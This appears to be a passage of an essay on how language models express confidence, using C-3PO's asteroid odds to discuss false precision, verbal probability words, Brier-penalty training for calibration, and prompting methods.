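People often trust exact numbers more than round ones. This usually makes sense, because people who have measured something tend to give more digits than people who are guessing. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be exact only when that is warranted and useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could exploit this trust. In Zhang and Schwarz's earlier experiments, exactness stopped influencing listeners who had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. Han has such doubts about C-3PO, but a chatbot user who takes the program for an expert may not.

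US intelligence officials feared that exact probabilities would make readers trust a forecast too much, and these results are some evidence that they were right. But the experiments used distances and prices, and people may react differently to probabilities.

Exactness can also backfire. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five experiments in which 1,320 experts and amateurs negotiated over real estate, jewelry, cars and jobs. The more exact the opening offer, the more it influenced the amateurs. With experts, exactness helped up to a point and then hurt, because they took too many digits as a sign of incompetence. Giving the experts a good reason for the figure removed the harm.

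The mathematician John D. Cook describes a similar split among viewers of the fictional scenes. Viewers who are bad with numbers think the character must be brilliant, while those who are good with them hear a joke. In his example, the engineer Scotty says the ship will blow up in 20 seconds, and Spock corrects him to 19.81, which takes longer to say than the 0.19 seconds in dispute. Cook calls excessive precision "the mark of the intern". An expert and a layman both say the distance around a circle about a mile across is about three miles, but the intern finds a calculator and says 3.14159265.

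### What users think a model knows

Chatbots usually give an explanation instead of a number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. Participants who read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o generally overestimated the chance that each was right.

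People reading the models' explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' token probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

The size of the overestimate depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who assume that a chatbot is usually right would overestimate its accuracy less on everyday questions, most of which it answers correctly.

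In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted the answers with surer wording more, as they should. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them spot mistakes.

The researchers then simulated matching the wording to the model's token probability by keeping only the collected responses in which the two already matched. In that subset, people's trust followed the model's accuracy more closely. This worked because the token probabilities were informative. Matching the wording to a number the model writes out, such as the 95 that GPT-5.2 usually gives, might help much less.

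Better-matched wording didn't make the participants' own answers more accurate, because most participants didn't know the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model would have been right 39%. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to someone who can look up the answer, ask an expert or choose a safer course.

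### Words and numbers

A phrase like "I am somewhat sure" has to mean the same thing to the model and the reader. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models for the probability described by each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their probabilities matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. "Possible" is a poor word for a forecast because some people take it to mean almost zero and others about half.

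If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would sum to 100%. They sum to about 85% for people and 96% for the models, so the models place the two words about five points higher, on average, than people do. If a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely", a patient will tend to picture a slightly smaller risk than the number the model gives for that word. However, the human studies predate chatbots, and the test gave the words without context.

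Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. The small GPT-5.4 nano was off by 27 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time (25 points). When asked to explain its answers, GPT-5.4 nano once put "impossible" at 90%. A developer who wants a small model to use words should therefore give it a fixed list of words and their ranges instead of relying on the model's own interpretation.

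Giving the number avoids the translation, and it also helps forecasters keep credibility when an unlikely event happens. In Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), *When unlikely outcomes occur*, participants saw forecasts that an event was improbable, and the event then happened. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had given a number, and it made no difference whether the number was a single figure or a range. That is fair to a good forecaster, but it would also protect a bad one. After each escape, C-3PO could point out that he never put the chance at zero, and only his full record would show how weak that excuse is.

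### Han needs odds for both options

Even if 3,720 to 1 were perfectly calibrated, Han couldn't use it alone to decide whether to fly into the asteroids. Four fighters are chasing him, so he also needs the odds of surviving if he stays in open space. "Never tell me the odds!" is a reasonable reply when the odds cover only one of his options.

Suppose Han values escape at 1, death at 0 and capture at some number *c* in between. He has a chance *p* of getting through the asteroids and a chance *e* of outrunning the fighters in the open. If failure means death among the asteroids and capture in the open, he should fly in when:

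*p* > *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*

The table uses invented values for the open-space option.

| Chance of outrunning the fighters | Value of capture | The asteroids must offer more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01% |
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 14.5% |

C-3PO's figure is about 0.027%, which is high enough in the first two rows. A chance that small can therefore be worth taking when capture is otherwise nearly certain, but only if capture is almost as bad as death, for instance because the Empire would execute everyone aboard. If capture is worth even a hundredth as much as escape, perhaps because prisoners sometimes get away, C-3PO's odds favor surrender.

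Han might still fly in because he disagrees with C-3PO about *p*. In the earlier example of ace pilots, two impressive feats raised his chance to about 18%, which is enough in every row. Or he might accept the 0.027% and dread capture more. Better flight records could settle the first disagreement but not the second, because it is about what Han values, as is Spooner's objection to the robot that saved him.

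The table also shows when more digits would be useless. If C-3PO's figure came from two survivors in 7,442 flights, the true rate for such pilots could plausibly be from about 0.003% to 0.1%. Every rate in that range is too low in the last three rows, so in those cases Han would only need to know that the rate was far below 1%.

### Training with a scoring rule

Developers ask their models to be calibrated. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Spec also asks models to express doubt in ordinary language unless the user wants a number or the subject calls for one.

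Common ways of training reasoning models don't reward that ranking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward more common. The reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from it:

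reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Usual reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 95% | 1 | 0.998 |
| Right | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 95% | 0 | −0.90 |

If giving no answer earns zero, these rewards follow OpenAI's ranking exactly.

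The Brier penalty is proper, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states it, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right.

The log penalty would break this second incentive. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and states 50% confidence, its expected score is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 1 bit, or −0.5. It would score zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with any proper rule whose penalties have a limit.

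They trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. Two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets. The gaps in the table are average differences between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

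| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Gap, similar questions | Gap, unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the gap on familiar material. On unfamiliar questions, the gap was still large, at 21 points. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers to these questions, so its probabilities for them could add up to more than 100%.

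When the model trained with the usual reward was asked to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its gap fell only from 37 points to 34. A separate model trained to grade the first model's answers did much better, with gaps of 7 and 24 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from training confidence on actual results, which the new reward does without a second large model.

One version trained on math started with 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the smallest gaps of the math-trained versions, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 44%, compared with 51% without the examples.

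*AlphaBet* applies a Brier reward to forecasts of real events. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, on 1,028 events from a prediction market. On several dates before each event was decided, the model searched the news available at the time and made a forecast. On two sets of later questions, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 and from 0.612 to 0.528. These are full Brier scores, which run from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, so the model was only slightly better on the first set before training. It improved partly by finding better evidence and partly by turning that evidence into better probabilities.

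The paper also identifies a training step that can spoil a proper reward. The model makes several forecasts for the same question, and the training method compares each score with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by how much the group's scores vary. Suppose the true chance is 80% and all the forecasts are close to it. A small change in the forecast then alters the Brier penalty about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the variation removes this fourfold difference, so the non-events count only a quarter as much as they should. The odds the training aims for rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which is 94%. As the forecasts move up, the target moves further still. The researchers left out the division, and their tests confirmed that including it made the probabilities worse while hardly changing how often the outcome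 the model rated most likely happened.

None of this training would teach a model to give good odds in the thousands. Under the Brier reward, a model that says 0% for a 1-in-3,721 chance loses less than a ten-millionth of a point on average. The log rule would penalize that answer heavily, but it also creates the incentive to give wrong answers on purpose. Forecasting avoids that problem, because the model can't choose an outcome it knows is false. Someone training C-3PO to forecast survival could therefore use the log rule, given data from a great many flights.

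### Practice, digits and prompts

Some methods leave the model unchanged. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues have a model play 50 rounds of a quiz scored by a version of the log rule. On a four-choice question, 90% confidence earns 55 points if the answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, a right answer earns only 5 more points, but a wrong one loses 187 in total. They then put a record of all 50 rounds before every new question, along with the instruction "Let's think step by step."

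Across four models and three sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 31 points to 13. The practice alone reduced it only to 28, while the step-by-step instruction alone reduced it to 17.

Much of the improvement in calibration came from getting more answers right, because a model that always gives high confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises. On school math problems, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 13% right to 82%, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 83 points to 11. Its average confidence must have been about 96% at first and could still have been as high as 93% afterwards.

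The method did less for models that were already good. The gap for OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 10 points to 9, and the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Another method gets finer numbers from the token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) average over the possible digits, weighted by probability. If the model gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second digit a 100% chance of being 5, the result is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92.

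Averaging increased the number of different confidence values from Qwen3-32B from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227, depending on the task. The extra values helped in setting a cutoff. In one task, a user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to throw out 40% of the answers with the original values, because no cutoff fell in the right place, but only 28% with the averaged ones.

The average calibration gap hardly changed, going from 23.5 points to 23.4. An averaged figure like 92.3% is therefore good for sorting answers, but showing it to users would be false precision like C-3PO's. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

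The easiest option is to change the prompt. A scale of 0 to 20 helped in the tests by Dai and Wang, but most other wording changes have done little for forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 37 changes to a basic prompt on four models that are now old, using 100 questions about events in December 2024. The table shows how some of these prompt changes affected the Brier score. A positive number means the forecasts got worse.

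| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| The forecast will receive a Brier score | +0.006 |
| Don't unnecessarily favor round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning, updating step by step | +0.030 |
| Write five candidate answers, then choose the best | +0.033 |

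Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis. The two prompts about similar cases passed a simpler test, so asking for a reference class could plausibly help a little. Discouraging round numbers didn't help, which fits the earlier finding that extra digits are useful only when the forecaster has enough information to justify them.

The Bayesian prompt worsened the models' scores by 0.03, which erased most of their advantage over saying 50% every time. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. With the Bayesian prompt, their forecasts averaged 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the basic prompt. The models had apparently copied the form of a careful calculation and made more confident forecasts without any new information.

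Another prompt let the models decline to forecast, and they declined about 40% of the time. The forecasts they did make were no more accurate than their usual forecasts for the same questions.

### C-3PO's line, rewritten

A better version of the asteroid line would say which flights the odds come from, give a range, compare the options and mention C-3PO's record. This one uses the flight records that Kurt invented and a made-up figure for open space:

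> "Of 7,442 ships that flew into fields like this one, sir, two came out. For an average pilot that is about 1 in 4,000, though it could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 30,000. You may be much better than average, but I have no figures for that. If we stay out here, I give us less than 1 chance in 10,000 of getting away, but they may take us alive. Master Luke survived the last time I gave odds like these."

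The first sentence lets Han object that he is not like those pilots, and C-3PO concedes the point without guessing how much it matters. C-3PO mentions that the fighters may take them alive and leaves Han to decide how to value capture. The last sentence refers to the 725 to 1 on Hoth, the only odds he has announced earlier in the film.

Rounding 3,720 to 4,000 adds only about a millionth of a bit to the expected log penalty. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* argues against rounding as a way to show doubt, and recommends that a forecaster who believes 12% say 12% and add how firm the number is. That is good advice for 12%, where the second digit may contain information. With only two survivors, C-3PO's second digit contains almost none, and the range already shows how firm his number is.

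The speech is much too long for a chase, but a shorter version keeps the most useful parts: "About 1 in 4,000 for an average pilot, sir, but our chances are worse out here." It is hardly longer than the original line, and Han could act on it.

One good line wouldn't make C-3PO a model of calibration, because calibration is a property of a whole record. A story would have to show several things:

- His forecasts usually come true, including the dull ones. Long shots should nearly always fail, which means that some missions he warns against have to end badly.
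- He revises his odds as things change. If the two halves of the asteroid field are equally dangerous, a starting chance of 1 in 3,721 becomes 1 in 61 once the ship is halfway through, so C-3PO should now say 60 to 1. After several surprising escapes, he should also start giving Han better odds from the beginning.
- He sometimes refuses to give a number, as Maggy should have, and says what he would need to know first.

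This is only an illustration. Text about AI can change how a model behaves, but nobody has tested whether scenes like these would improve the probabilities a model gives.
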